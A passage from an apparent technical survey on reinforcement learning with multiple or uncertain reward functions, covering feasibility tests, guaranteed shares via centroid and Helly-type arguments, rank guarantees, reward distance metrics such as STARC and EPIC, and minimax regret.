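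Solvers also accept solutions that violate constraints slightly, often by about 10⁻⁶, so a reported margin of 10⁻⁷ or −10⁻⁷ is not evidence for or against feasibility. Errors in the flow constraints matter more because they accumulate over time. If they add up to e across all states, the time shares in the solution can differ from those of the actual policy by up to e/(1 − γ) in total. With 100 states, an error of 10⁻⁶ in each, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the returns could be wrong by up to 0.01, which is half of example A's margin for the thresholds (0.7, 0.4).

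The remedy is to recompute the policy's returns and compare them with the thresholds, rather than rely on the solver's own figures. For a fixed policy, this means solving one system of linear equations. If the margin was negative, the certificate should be checked instead, and accepted only if the gap is larger than any possible rounding error. If both checks fail, the result is too close to call. An exact solver that works with fractions can settle even a margin of zero, but it takes longer.

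Units cause a different problem. Multiplying a reward function and its threshold by 100 leaves the sign of the margin unchanged, but it changes the margin's size and the policy that the programme returns. In example A, with the original thresholds (0.7, 0.4), rescaling reward 2 this way raises the margin from 0.02 to about 0.033 and the probability of action 1 from 0.3 to about 0.333. The new policy clears the threshold for reward 2 by only 0.0003 in the old units. This happens because the programme gives equal weight to a surplus of 0.01 under every reward function, and after the change a surplus of 0.01 in reward 2 is worth only 0.0001 in the old units.

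To avoid this, we can replace t in each inequality by σᵢ t, where σᵢ is a suitable scale for that reward function, such as the difference between its best and worst returns. The margin is then a fraction of each range. Scaling also protects small thresholds from the solver's tolerance. A tolerance of one in a million makes a threshold on a failure rate of one in ten million meaningless unless someone rescales it first. Another option is to maximise one return while holding the others at their thresholds, which Forejt and colleagues call a numerical query. With reward 2 held at 0.5 in example A, reward 1 can reach at most 2/3, which is about 0.033 short of 0.7, and this shortfall is in the units of reward 1 alone. But the query has no answer if the other thresholds conflict with one another.

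Finally, a verdict applies to only one distribution over starting states. With a single reward function, some policy is optimal from every starting state, but Tercan and Ozay point out that this is no longer true once there are thresholds. In example B, the policy that leaves A with probability 0.1 and then stays in B is acceptable from A. If it starts in B, it never visits A and gets nothing under reward 1, even though other policies can meet both thresholds from B.

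Certificates of infeasibility transfer better. The dual's inequalities don't involve the starting distribution, so the same v and w limit the margin for any start. Suppose the thresholds in example B are 0.6 and 0.45. With equal weights every step is worth 0.5, and v = 5 in both states satisfies the inequalities, since 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. The best weighted return is therefore 0.5 wherever the agent starts, which is below the weighted threshold of 0.525, so the list is infeasible from every start. Tercan and Ozay compared this kind of limit with two others on the constrained problem and found it the tightest, and it requires solving only one problem. However, it can only prove infeasibility. Proving that a list is feasible from a new starting distribution requires finding a policy.

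## How the number and dimension of the rewards limit one policy

The linear programme tests one list of reward functions at a time and needs every function to be fully specified. Designers often need an answer before they have that information. They may know only that ten people will use a system, or that everyone who judges it will care about speed, cost and noise, but not how much weight each person gives to each. They can still use the number of reward functions and the number of features those functions combine to find a standard that some single policy is guaranteed to meet for everyone. Examples show that no higher standard can be guaranteed in general.

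### Adding reward functions to a list

Adding a reward function never enlarges the set of acceptable policies, so it never lowers the minimax regret. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) use this fact to save computation in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. Their algorithm divides candidate environments, which may differ in rewards and transition probabilities, into groups that share a policy. Before looking for the best policy for a whole group, it briefly examines pairs within the group. If any pair forces more regret than the best grouping found so far, every policy for the whole group must also exceed that regret, so the algorithm moves on.

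Some additions leave the set of acceptable policies exactly as it was. Suppose a policy meets a maximum-regret standard under every reward function on a list. It then meets the same standard under every weighted average of them, so the whole reward hull comes free. To prove this, write Reg(π, r) for the regret of policy π under r. Let r_w = Σ wᵢ rᵢ be a weighted average, as before, and let π* be the best policy for it. Returns are linear in the reward function, so

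Reg(π, r_w) = J(π*, r_w) − J(π, r_w) = Σ wᵢ [ J(π*, rᵢ) − J(π, rᵢ) ] ≤ Σ wᵢ Reg(π, rᵢ).

The last step holds because π* can't do better under rᵢ than the best policy for rᵢ. Regret is therefore convex in the reward function, which means the regret under an average of rewards is at most the average of the regrets under each. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so if the regret under every reward on the list is at most ε, the regret under r_w is too.

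The curvature comes from the best return J*(r_w), since the policy's own return is linear in the weights. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best return is convex and piecewise linear in the weights. In example A, with reward pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), let w be the weight on reward 1. The best weighted return falls from 1 to 0.6 as w goes from 0 to 0.4, stays at 0.6 until w reaches 0.6, and then climbs back to 1. Action 3 earns 0.6 for every w, so its regret is 0.4 under each of the two original reward functions and zero under their equal average.

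Convexity also makes some infinite reward sets manageable. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider all reward functions that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Such a set is a polytope, and every reward function in it is a weighted average of the corners, so a policy that has low regret at the corners has low regret throughout the set. There may still be too many corners to list.

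Fixed returns work in a similar way, since a policy that meets every threshold also meets the weighted threshold under r_w. Relative return does not, because a policy can have a lower relative return under an average of reward functions than under each of them. One example has a single state, three actions and four reward functions. One function gives 1 for action 1, one gives −1 for action 1, and the other two do the same for action 2. All other rewards are 0. A policy that takes actions 1 and 2 with probability one half each has a relative return of 0.5 under all four. The average of the two functions with negative rewards gives −0.5 for actions 1 and 2 and 0 for action 3. Under this average the policy does as badly as any policy can, so its relative return is 0.

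Choosing another policy may not help. If the standard is a relative return of 0.4, some policy satisfies the original list, but none satisfies the longer one, because each of the three actions would need a probability of at least 0.4. The policy's regret is 0.5 under both the average and the four original functions, but the gap between the best and worst returns shrinks from 1 to 0.5 under the average because the two penalties partly offset each other. Under this standard, a designer who cares about an average has to include that average in the list.

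### Counting reward functions

With m reward functions, some policy always has a relative return of at least 1/m under each of them. One such policy comes from taking the best policy for each reward function and averaging their m occupancy measures with equal weights. As before, this average corresponds to an ordinary policy. Under reward function rᵢ, the policy that is best for rᵢ has a relative return of 1 and each of the others has at least 0, so the averaged policy has at least 1/m.

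For some lists of m reward functions, no policy can achieve a relative return above 1/m under all of them. One example is a problem with one state and m actions, where reward function i gives 1 for action i and 0 for the rest. A policy's relative return under reward function i is then the probability that it chooses action i. The m probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/m or less.

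A required share α can therefore always be met for m reward functions when m is at most 1/α. A standard of 0.5 can be met for two reward functions, 0.3 for three, and 0.1 for ten, whatever the environment and however sharply the reward functions conflict. With more reward functions, one policy may still meet the standard, but this has to be checked in each case. If the required shares differ, with αᵢ for reward function i, mixing the best policies in those proportions works as long as the αᵢ add up to no more than 1. A hospital that must reach 0.7 for patients can thus promise 0.2 to its accountants and 0.1 to its suppliers before it knows anything about their reward functions.

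No policy can guarantee more than one half under two opposite reward functions, whatever the environment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures a policy's loss as a proportion, so units don't matter, and observes that negating a reward function flips this proportion, so a policy that loses a tenth under r loses nine tenths under −r. If the set of possible reward functions includes both, and the agent can't learn which is right, its worst-case loss is at least half. The pump's farmers and neighbours have exactly opposed reward functions, so no policy can do better for both than running the pump half the time, which gives each of them 0.5.

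When the reward functions are known, rescaling each as for relative return and solving the single-reward problem for their sum shows whether 1/m is the best possible. If the highest total return for the sum is S, no policy can give every reward function more than S/m, because the smallest of m numbers can't exceed their average. So if S is 1, then 1/m is the limit.

If S is greater than 1, some policy gives every reward function a share above 1/m. This follows from the duality formula for the margin. With the rescaled reward functions and all thresholds at zero, the margin is the highest common share, and it equals the lowest value of J*(r_w) over all choices of weights. If the weights are equal, J*(r_w) is S/m, which is more than 1/m. If they are unequal, some reward function has a weight above 1/m, and the best policy for that function earns at least that weight under r_w. So J*(r_w) is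 above 1/m for every choice of weights.

In example A, the relative returns of action 3 add up to 1.2, so the limit is 0.6, which action 3 reaches under both reward functions. In example B, where the agent divides its time between two states, the relative returns add up to 1 under every policy, so the standard of one half left no margin.

### Counting features

The bound based on the number of rewards weakens quickly as that number grows. For a thousand customers, it guarantees each one only a thousandth of the improvement from their worst policy to their best. But a thousand customers of a delivery service may all care only about speed and cost, and differ only in how they weigh the two.

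Suppose every reward function combines k features, which are fixed functions φ₁, …, φₖ of the state and action:

r(s, a) = c₀ + c₁ φ₁(s, a) + … + cₖ φₖ(s, a).

The numbers c differ between reward functions. A policy's k feature averages are the expected returns it would have if each feature were a reward function, and its return under r depends only on these averages. Let F be the set of all vectors of feature averages that policies can achieve. Feature averages are linear in the occupancy measure, so F is a polytope, generally with far fewer dimensions than the polytope of occupancy measures. The number k counts only features that vary independently, so three features that add up to 1 under every policy count as two.

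The centroid of F is the average of all its points. A policy whose feature averages lie at the centroid has a relative return of at least 1/(k + 1) under every reward function that combines these features, however many such functions there are. With two features, each of the thousand customers therefore gets a relative return of at least one third. The agent can choose this policy before the customers state their preferences, because the centroid depends only on the features and the environment.

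This follows from a classical inequality about convex bodies. Every reward function defines a direction in feature space. F lies between two hyperplanes perpendicular to that direction, one touching it where the return is worst and the other where it is best. By the inequality, the centroid of F is at least 1/(k + 1) of the way from each hyperplane to the other. *A general functional version of Grünbaum's inequality* (Alonso-Gutiérrez, Marín Sola and colleagues, 2024) attributes the result to Minkowski for two and three dimensions and to Radon for any number of dimensions.

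*Arranging convex bodies for maximum intersection volume* (Feldman, 2026) gives a proof that compares the body with a cone. For a fixed reward function, let t be the relative return, which runs from 0 to 1 across F, and let A(t) be the (k − 1)-dimensional volume of the slice of F where the relative return equals t. The relative return at the centroid is the average of t, weighted by A(t).

With one feature, F is an interval and its centroid is the midpoint, which gives one half. With more features, a theorem of Brunn shows that g(t) = A(t)^(1/(k−1)) is concave, meaning its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. For a cone with the same volume as F, its base at the worst end (t = 0) and its tip at the best end (t = 1), g(t) is proportional to 1 − t.

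Because the g of F is concave and not negative at t = 1, its ratio to 1 − t never decreases as t grows. The slices of F are therefore no larger than the cone's up to some value of t, and no smaller after it. Since the total volumes are equal, F has more of its volume towards the best end, and its centroid can't be lower than the cone's. For the cone, the average of t is

∫ t (1 − t)^(k−1) dt / ∫ (1 − t)^(k−1) dt = 1/(k + 1),

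with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For two features the cone is a triangle, whose centroid is one third of the way from its base to the opposite corner.

The example that showed the count bound cannot be improved shows the same for this bound. With k + 1 actions in one state, let feature j be 1 for action j and 0 otherwise, for j from 1 to k. The reward function that gives 1 for the last action is 1 minus the sum of the features, so k features cover all k + 1 reward functions. Their best common share is 1/(k + 1). For m reward functions over k features, the two bounds together guarantee the larger of 1/m and 1/(k + 1), so the feature bound improves on the count bound only if m is at least k + 2.

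Feldman shows that the centroid reaches exactly 1/(k + 1) in a direction only if the body is a cone in that direction, and that a body with two or more dimensions is a cone in only finitely many directions. All but finitely many reward functions and their rescaled copies therefore get more than 1/(k + 1).

The centroid of F and the centroid of the occupancy polytope can correspond to policies with different returns. Suppose a state has ten actions and the only feature is 1 for action 1 and 0 for the other nine. The feature average can be anything from 0 to 1, so F is an interval with its centroid at 0.5, and a policy with that average takes action 1 half the time. The centroid of the occupancy polytope is the policy that takes all ten actions equally often, so its feature average is 0.1. Under a reward function that gives more reward for action 1 than for the others, the first policy has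 a relative return of 0.5 and the second has 0.1. Adding an exact copy of an action shifts the centroid of the occupancy polytope but leaves F unchanged.

### How the shape of the polytope changes the bound

If a designer allows every possible combination of the features, the best common share depends only on the shape of F, through its Minkowski measure of symmetry. For each direction, two parallel flat boundaries enclose the body and touch it on opposite sides. Any point inside the body has a ratio between its larger and smaller distances from these boundaries, and this ratio varies with the direction. The measure is found by taking each point's largest ratio and choosing the point where it is lowest. *Banach-Mazur distance and related methods of comparing convex bodies* (2026) explains that the measure equals 1 for bodies with a centre of symmetry and reaches its maximum, the dimension,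 only for simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of the triangle.

If the measure is s, the smaller distance at the best point is always at least 1/(s + 1) of the total, and no policy that must serve every combination of the features can guarantee a larger share. The guaranteed share is one third for a triangle (s = 2) and one half for a rectangle (s = 1). *Sharpening Geometric Inequalities using Computable Symmetry Measures* (2013) shows a plane figure with s = 3/2, for which the share is 2/5. Rescaling the features doesn't change s, because s stays the same under any linear stretching or shearing of the body.

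The pump's rectangle thus allows one policy a relative return of 0.5 under every reward function, although it has two dimensions and the dimension bound guarantees only 1/3. The gap is much larger in bigger environments of this kind. Suppose there are 100 states, all reachable, with 10 actions each, and the actions don't affect the transitions. Each state has nine free action probabilities, since the tenth follows from them, so the occupancy polytope has 900 dimensions and the dimension bound for arbitrary reward functions is 1/901. But a policy that chooses all 10 actions with equal probability in every state has a relative return of at least 1/10, whatever the number of states. This is because its expected reward in each state is at least a tenth of the way from the worst action's reward to the best action's, and the time spent in each state is the same under all policies.

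This argument fails once actions affect where the agent goes. In a long corridor where one wrong step ends the run, an agent that acts at random almost never reaches a reward at the far end, and its relative return may be close to zero. The centroid still guarantees a relative return of 1/(k + 1), but the corresponding policy has to favor the correct steps down the corridor.

### Tracing a conflict to a few reward functions

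When a long list is infeasible, the number of features also limits how many reward functions it takes to explain why. This limit comes from Helly's theorem, which Amenta, De Loera and Soberón (2015), in *Helly's Theorem*, state for finitely many convex sets in d-dimensional space: if every d + 1 of them have a point in common, then all of them do. For intervals on a line, for instance, if every two of them overlap, then all of them share a point.

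The points of F that meet a reward function's threshold form a convex set, because F is a polytope and the threshold cuts it along a flat boundary. An acceptable policy exists exactly when the sets for all the reward functions share a point. F has k dimensions, one for each feature, so by Helly's theorem any infeasible list of reward functions contains an infeasible sublist of at most k + 1. If only one feature matters, two reward functions are always enough to explain the conflict, because one requires more of the feature than the other allows.

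The proof starts with k + 2 convex sets, of which every k + 1 share a point. For each set i, choose a point pᵢ that lies in all the other sets. This gives k + 2 points in k dimensions. By Radon's theorem, these points can be split into two groups so that some point q is a weighted average of the points in each group. For any set i, the point pᵢ belongs to one of the groups, and every point in the other group lies in set i. Since q is a weighted average of those points and set i is convex, q also lies in set i. This holds for every i, so q lies in all the sets. For longer lists, *Finitely many implies infinitely many* (2024) replaces two of the sets with their intersection and repeats the argument with one set fewer.

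The smallest interesting example has one state, three actions and three reward functions, each of which gives 1 for a different action and 0 for the others. The threshold is 0.4 for all three. Any two of the reward functions are compatible, since a policy can take the two relevant actions with probability 0.5 each. Satisfying all three would require probabilities that add up to at least 1.2, which is impossible, so a designer who tested only pairs would miss the conflict. Weighting the reward functions equally certifies the conflict, because the best return under their average is 1/3, which is below 0.4. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so k is 2, and the infeasible sublist has k + 1 = 3 members.

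In higher dimensions, the same thing can happen with larger groups. The introductory article *Helly's Theorem* (2026) gives the example of the equations x = 0, y = 0, z = 0 and x + y + z = 1. Any three of them have a common solution, but all four do not. The same is true of four reward functions that each require a probability of at least 0.3 on a different action. Any three require a total probability of 0.9, which one policy can provide, but all four require 1.2, which is more than the available probability of 1.

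Helly's theorem still applies when all the thresholds rise by the same amount, so the whole list remains feasible exactly as long as every sublist of k + 1 does. The margin of the list is therefore the smallest margin among those sublists. In the example with three actions, each pair has a margin of 0.1 and the triple has a margin of about −0.067. If we use regret instead of return, the minimax regret of a long list is the largest minimax regret among its sublists of k + 1.

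The theorem makes the result of a test easier to use, but it doesn't make testing faster. For a hundred reward functions over three features, a single linear programme decides the full list sooner than we could check all 3,921,225 sublists of four. If the list is infeasible, the weights that certify it could be spread over all hundred reward functions. Restricting the programme to an infeasible sublist of four gives a certificate with positive weights on at most four. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) explains that, for flat cuts, Helly's theorem is equivalent to Carathéodory's, by which any average of points in d dimensions is also an average of at most d + 1 of them. So if a hundred users disagree over three features and no policy satisfies them all, there is a group of at most four who can't all have what they require, and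 there may be several such groups.

*Finitely many implies infinitely many* shows that the theorem also holds for an infinite list of sets if every set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and at least one is bounded. Both conditions hold here because F is a closed, bounded polytope. So a reward set with infinitely many functions over k features is feasible whenever every subset of k + 1 of them is.

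The dimension bound also follows from the count bound. For any k + 1 reward functions, the count bound provides a policy with a relative return of at least 1/(k + 1) under each. Every k + 1 of the corresponding sets therefore share a point, which implies that all the sets share one. This proof is shorter than the one with slices, but unlike the centroid, it doesn't identify the policy.

All of this depends on convexity, which an agent gets by being free to randomise. If the unknowns must be whole numbers, the smallest set of conflicting conditions may be much larger. Averkov and Weismantel (2010), in *Transversal Numbers over Subsets of Linear Spaces*, recall that any infeasible system of linear inequalities in d whole-number unknowns has an infeasible subsystem of at most 2^d inequalities, compared with d + 1 when the unknowns can be any real numbers. For ten unknowns, these limits are 1,024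 and 11.

### A guarantee on rank

Relative return can be very low for everyone when there are many reward functions and many dimensions, but this problem doesn't extend to rank, the share of the occupancy polytope that a policy beats. Alamdari and colleagues prove that every environment has a policy whose rank is at least 1/e, or about 37%, under every reward function, however many there are. (This excludes reward functions under which all policies do equally well.) They take the idea from research on dividing indivisible goods, where the known general guarantee is half as large and depends on an unproved conjecture.

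The policy in question is the centroid of the occupancy polytope. For a given reward function, the policies that do no better than the centroid lie on one side of a flat cut through it. Grünbaum's inequality limits how unequal the two sides can be. In d dimensions, each side has at least

(d/(d + 1))^d

of the total volume. This fraction is 1/2 for one dimension, 4/9 for two, about 0.387 for nine, and it approaches 1/e from above as d grows. With ℓ state-action pairs, the polytope has at most ℓ − 1 dimensions because its entries add up to 1. The guaranteed rank is therefore at least ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which is always more than 1/e.

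Cones again give the extreme case. The centroid of a cone is d/(d + 1) of the way from the tip to the base. A cut through the centroid parallel to the base leaves a smaller copy of the cone at the tip. Its lengths are d/(d + 1) times those of the original, which gives the volume in the formula. Alonso-Gutiérrez and colleagues derive both Grünbaum's inequality and the Minkowski–Radon bound from a single result on concave functions. According to *An improved stability result for Grünbaum's inequality* (2024), only cones reach the limit exactly, and bodies that nearly reach it are close to cones. The pump's rectangle is far from a cone, and any line through its centre divides it in half. Running the pump half the time by day and half the time by night therefore has a rank of 50% under every reward function.

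To see how good a policy with a guaranteed rank is, consider one state with ℓ actions and the policy that takes all of them equally often, which is the centroid. On one kind of list, each reward function gives 1 for a different action and 0 for the rest. The other kind uses −1 instead of 1. The table shows how the centroid does under every reward function on each list.

| Number of actions | Relative return, rewards | Rank, rewards | Relative return, penalties | Rank, penalties |
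|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 56% | 0.67 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 61% | 0.90 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 63% | 0.99 | 37% |

With ten actions, the guaranteed rank is about 39%. Under the rewards, the centroid outperforms 61% of all policies, but its return is only 0.1, a tenth of the best policy's return. Under the penalties, it avoids 90% of the possible harm but only just reaches the guaranteed rank. A designer who treats rank as a measure of quality would prefer the result under the rewards, although it is far worse in terms of return.

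This happens because policies drawn at random from the polytope are mostly alike. With ten actions, few policies give any one action much more than a tenth of the probability. A policy that does slightly better than average therefore beats most others, even if the best policy is ten times as good. Under penalties, nearly all policies do well, and small differences determine their ranking.

The penalties also show that the guarantee can't be improved. Any policy gives some action a probability of at least 1/ℓ. For the reward function that penalises this action, the share of policies that do no better is at most ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which equals the guaranteed rank. Alamdari and colleagues try to show this with the list of rewards instead, but the volume they calculate is the share of policies that do at least as well as the chosen one, not the share that it beats. As the table shows, their example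 allows a common rank of 61% with ten actions. Their theorem and their claim that it is tight are still correct.

Alamdari and colleagues themselves warn that the centroid can be far from the best choice, since it takes no account of what the parties want. Another policy might have a rank of 99% for all of them. To find the highest common rank q, they use a binary search. For each trial value of q, they estimate by repeated volume calculations the return that corresponds to this rank under each reward function. These returns serve as thresholds in the usual linear programme. If it finds an acceptable policy, they try a higher q, and otherwise a lower one. (They also use ranks to decide which parties approve of a policy, which matters when not everyone's threshold can be met.)

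A policy that ranks above 99% of all policies can still have a low return. If a reward function gives 1 for one of ten actions and 0 for the others, a policy that takes the right action 40% of the time beats 99% of all policies. With 1,000 actions, taking the right one less than 0.5% of the time is enough. A rank guarantee is therefore most useful alongside a minimum return. The linear programme can test both at once by using the stricter of the two thresholds for each reward function. When reward functions are similar, the distance between them gives much stronger guarantees on return than their number or dimension can.

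## Reward sets given by ranges or constraints

Many reward sets have infinitely many members, so they cannot be listed. A designer may know only that an hour of pumping is worth between two and three euros. A program that learns rewards from data produces an estimate with some error, and a user's answers to a few questions rule out only the reward functions that contradict them. The resulting set may be a box (an interval for each state-action pair), a ball around an estimate, or a polytope defined by linear inequalities. If the set is small enough, its size alone guarantees that one policy has low regret under every member. For larger sets, exact tests can determine whether one policy is acceptable under every member. These tests take little computation when the policy must reach a fixed return, but a lot when it must have low regret.

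### A bound from distance alone

Suppose every reward function r in the set differs from a central one, r̂, by at most ρ at each state-action pair. (From here on ρ is a distance, not a relative return.) Write e for the difference r − r̂, π̂ for the policy that is optimal for the centre, and π* for the policy that is optimal for r. Because returns are linear in the reward function,

Reg(π̂, r) = [ J(π*, r̂) − J(π̂, r̂) ] + [ J(π*, e) − J(π̂, e) ] ≤ 0 + 2ρ.

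The first bracket can't be positive, since no policy has a higher return than π̂ under r̂. In the second bracket, each return is a weighted average of numbers between −ρ and ρ, so the two returns differ by at most 2ρ.

The bound of 2ρ is on regret per step, and total discounted regret is H = 1/(1 − γ) times as large. With γ = 0.99, H is 100, so a designer who accepts a total regret of 5 accepts 0.05 per step, and the bound allows ρ up to 0.025. For rewards between 0 and 1, that means knowing each reward to within 2.5% of the range. With γ = 0.999, the same total allows ρ only up to 0.0025. The bound does not depend on the number of states, features or reward functions. If a solver returns a policy that falls short of the best return under r̂ by δ, the bound becomes 2ρ + δ.

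The centre need not belong to the set. If any two members differ by at most D at each pair, then the midpoint between the lowest and highest reward at each pair is within D/2 of every member. The optimal policy for these midpoints therefore has regret of at most D, whereas using an arbitrary member as the centre would only guarantee regret of at most 2D.

A case with one state and two actions shows that the bound is tight for π̂. Suppose both actions have reward 0.5 under the central reward function r̂, while their true rewards can be anything from 0.5 − ρ to 0.5 + ρ. The actions tie under r̂, so a solver may return "always action 1". If the true reward is 0.5 − ρ for action 1 and 0.5 + ρ for action 2, the regret is 2ρ. A policy that picks each action with probability one half has regret equal to half the difference between the two rewards, which is at most ρ. No policy has a lower worst-case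 regret, because every policy gives one of the actions a probability of at most one half, and that action could be better than the other by 2ρ.

Randomising helps less when there are more tied actions. With ℓ tied actions, any policy gives some action a probability of at most 1/ℓ. If that action is worth 0.5 + ρ and the others are worth 0.5 − ρ, the regret is at least 2ρ(1 − 1/ℓ), or 1.8ρ for ten actions. Ties are the worst case. If one action is worth at least 2ρ more than every other under the central reward function, it is the best action under every reward function in the set, and its regret is zero.

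The bound also requires a limit on the error at every state-action pair, and a small average error is much weaker evidence of low regret. Suppose the errors average 0.01 over the 50 pairs of an environment with 10 states and 5 actions. One pair could have an error of 0.5 and the rest none, and the agent might spend nearly all its time at that pair. More generally, let the average give each pair a weight D(s, a), and suppose that neither π̂ nor π* spends more than a fraction K · D(s, a) of its time on any pair. Each return is then off by at most K times the average error, and the regret is at most 2K times that error. With equal weights, K can be as large as 50, so an average error of 0.01 allows a regret of up to 1.

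### Differences that never change the ranking

Two reward functions can be far apart and still rank all policies the same way. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) credits Skalse and Abate with a proof that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when one or more of three changes turn one function into the other. The first is multiplying the reward by a positive number. The second is moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward, which has no effect on reward functions of the form r(s, a). The third is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function on the states.

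Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why shaping is harmless. Over a whole run, the potential of each later state enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Shaping therefore shifts the returns of all policies by the same amount and leaves every regret unchanged. (A threshold on the return itself has to shift by that amount too.)

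In example B, an agent moves between states A and B with γ = 0.9, and reward 1 gives 1 for every step in A. The table adds the potential Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10. Its last column shows the rewards after value-adjusted levelling, a correction from Skalse and colleagues. This correction uses the value of each state under any fixed policy, here "always stay", where a state's value is the discounted sum of rewards the policy collects from that state onwards. It subtracts the current state's value from each reward and adds γ times the next state's value.

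| Move | Reward 1 | Reward 1 with shaping | Either one after levelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch from A to B | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Switch from B to A | 0 | −10 | 9 |

The original and shaped rewards differ by up to 10, so the distance bound allows a regret of 20, even though no policy can earn more than 1 and the true regret is zero. Levelling makes the two reward functions identical because it replaces each reward with the gain or loss from making that move once and then returning to the fixed policy.

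A sharper form of the distance bound ignores shaping without any such correction. The second bracket in the derivation is the difference between two returns under e, so

Reg(π̂, r) ≤ max J(π, e) − min J(π, e),

where both the maximum and the minimum run over all policies. A shaping term has the same return under every policy and contributes nothing to this gap. The gap is never larger than 2ρ, and computing it for one reward function takes two single-reward problems.

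A limit on regret has to take the scale of the reward functions into account, because regret depends on the units. For relative return, differences of scale are only misleading. Skalse and colleagues point out that a tiny reward function and its negative lie close together but rank the policies in opposite orders. Dividing each reward function by the difference between its best and worst returns before computing the gap solves this problem. The relative return of π̂ under r is then at least 1 minus the gap. If the gap between the centre and every member is at most 0.3, one policy has a relative return of at least 0.7 under all of them.

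This rescaled gap is one of a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues call STARC metrics. Each removes shaping and redistribution, divides out the scale and then measures a distance. For every metric in the family, they prove that a small distance limits the loss from following one reward function instead of another, as a share of the range of returns, and that a large distance implies a large loss for some pair of policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a measure with both properties must treat two reward functions as equal exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Any two such measures agree up to constant factors, so the main reason to invent a new one would be to get better constants, which determine how useful a guarantee is.

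The earlier EPIC distance, from Gleave and colleagues, can be computed without knowing the transition probabilities. It corrects for shaping with averages over fixed distributions of states and actions, then turns the correlation between the two corrected functions into a distance between 0 and 1. The regret per step is at most 16K times this distance times the size of the reward function, where K plays the same role as before but compares transitions rather than state-action pairs. With 10 states, 5 actions and equal weights, K can reach 500, so 16K can reach 8,000. The bound is loose, but it still holds if the environment changes. No distance that ignores the transition probabilities can also guarantee that distant reward functions lead to high regret, because all policies tie in an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does and rewards depend only on states.

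Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC does not limit the loss as a share of the range of returns, since a reward function can have large entries while the returns it allows hardly differ. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD (an earlier distance that does use the transition probabilities) and 0.856 for a STARC metric with levelling. A version of EPIC with other norms had a correlation of only 0.052. In a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate distances from samples, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90 instead of 0. The estimated distance between the reward function and its negative was 1.71. Such estimates can rank candidate reward functions, but an error of 0.9 is too large to support a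 guarantee.

### Testing a fixed return

When the distance bound is inconclusive, an exact test can show whether any policy is acceptable for the whole set. The easiest case is a box, where each reward can take any value in its own interval, with the same required return θ for every reward function. The shares of time in an occupancy measure are never negative, so every policy has its lowest return when all rewards are at the lower ends of their intervals. That reward function is in the box, so we only need to solve the environment for it. If the best return under it reaches θ, the optimal policy is acceptable for the whole box, and otherwise no policy is.

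The policy from this test can be deterministic, unlike the mixtures that finite lists often require. Grand-Clément shows this remains true when the transition probabilities are also uncertain, provided the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the others.

Uncertain rewards are often not independent of each other. If the rewards for two actions are either (1, 0) or (0, 1), choosing between the actions by coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. The smallest box around these two possibilities also contains (0, 0), so the test at the lower ends guarantees only 0. A policy that passes the test on the box is acceptable under every reward function in the original set, but a policy may fail because of reward functions that were never possible.

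For a ball, where the squared differences from r̂ may add up to at most ρ², the lowest return of a policy with occupancy measure x is

J(π, r̂) − ρ · √( Σ x(s, a)² ).

The penalty is smaller for policies that spread their time over more pairs, since the errors can't all be large at once. With two actions worth 0.5 each under r̂ and ρ = 0.2, always taking the same action guarantees 0.3, while choosing between them by coin toss guarantees about 0.36. Finding the policy with the highest guarantee is a convex problem, which standard solvers can handle.

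A polytope of reward functions needs only one linear programme, as Grand-Clément notes. Let the known facts be inequalities Σ Cⱼ(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ dⱼ, numbered by j. Give each a multiplier zⱼ ≥ 0, and choose the multipliers together with the occupancy measure x so as to maximise −Σ dⱼ zⱼ, subject to the flow constraints and

x(s, a) + Σ zⱼ Cⱼ(s, a) = 0 for every state s and action a.

Multiplying each inequality by its zⱼ and adding the results proves that the return of x is at least −Σ dⱼ zⱼ, so the programme finds a policy and the strongest available proof of its worst-case return at the same time.

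For any closed, bounded and convex set of reward functions, Grand-Clément proves that the highest return one policy can guarantee equals the lowest J*(r) in the set, where J*(r) is the best return under r alone. So if every reward function in the set has some policy that reaches θ, a single policy reaches θ under all of them. The list with (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows why convexity matters. Each function allows a return of 1, but their average allows only 0.5, so once the average is in the set, no policy can guarantee more than 0.5. With a convex set, seeing the rewards during the run can't raise this guarantee, because even an agent that knew r from the start could not exceed J*(r), and the single policy already guarantees the lowest J*(r) in the set.

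### Minimax regret by constraint generation

Regret is harder because it depends on what the agent could have got as well as on what it got. Suppose action 1 is worth exactly 0.5 and action 2 is worth between 0.4 and 1. Action 1 has the higher lower bound, but its regret is 0.5 if action 2 turns out to be worth 1. Always taking action 2 has a regret of at most 0.1. Taking action 2 with probability 5/6, and action 1 otherwise, lowers the maximum regret to 1/12, or about 0.083.

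Regan and Boutilier describe minimax regret as a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an opponent then chooses a reward function from the set and a rival policy so that the rival wins by as much as possible:

minimax regret = min over π of max over r and π′ of [ J(π′, r) − J(π, r) ].

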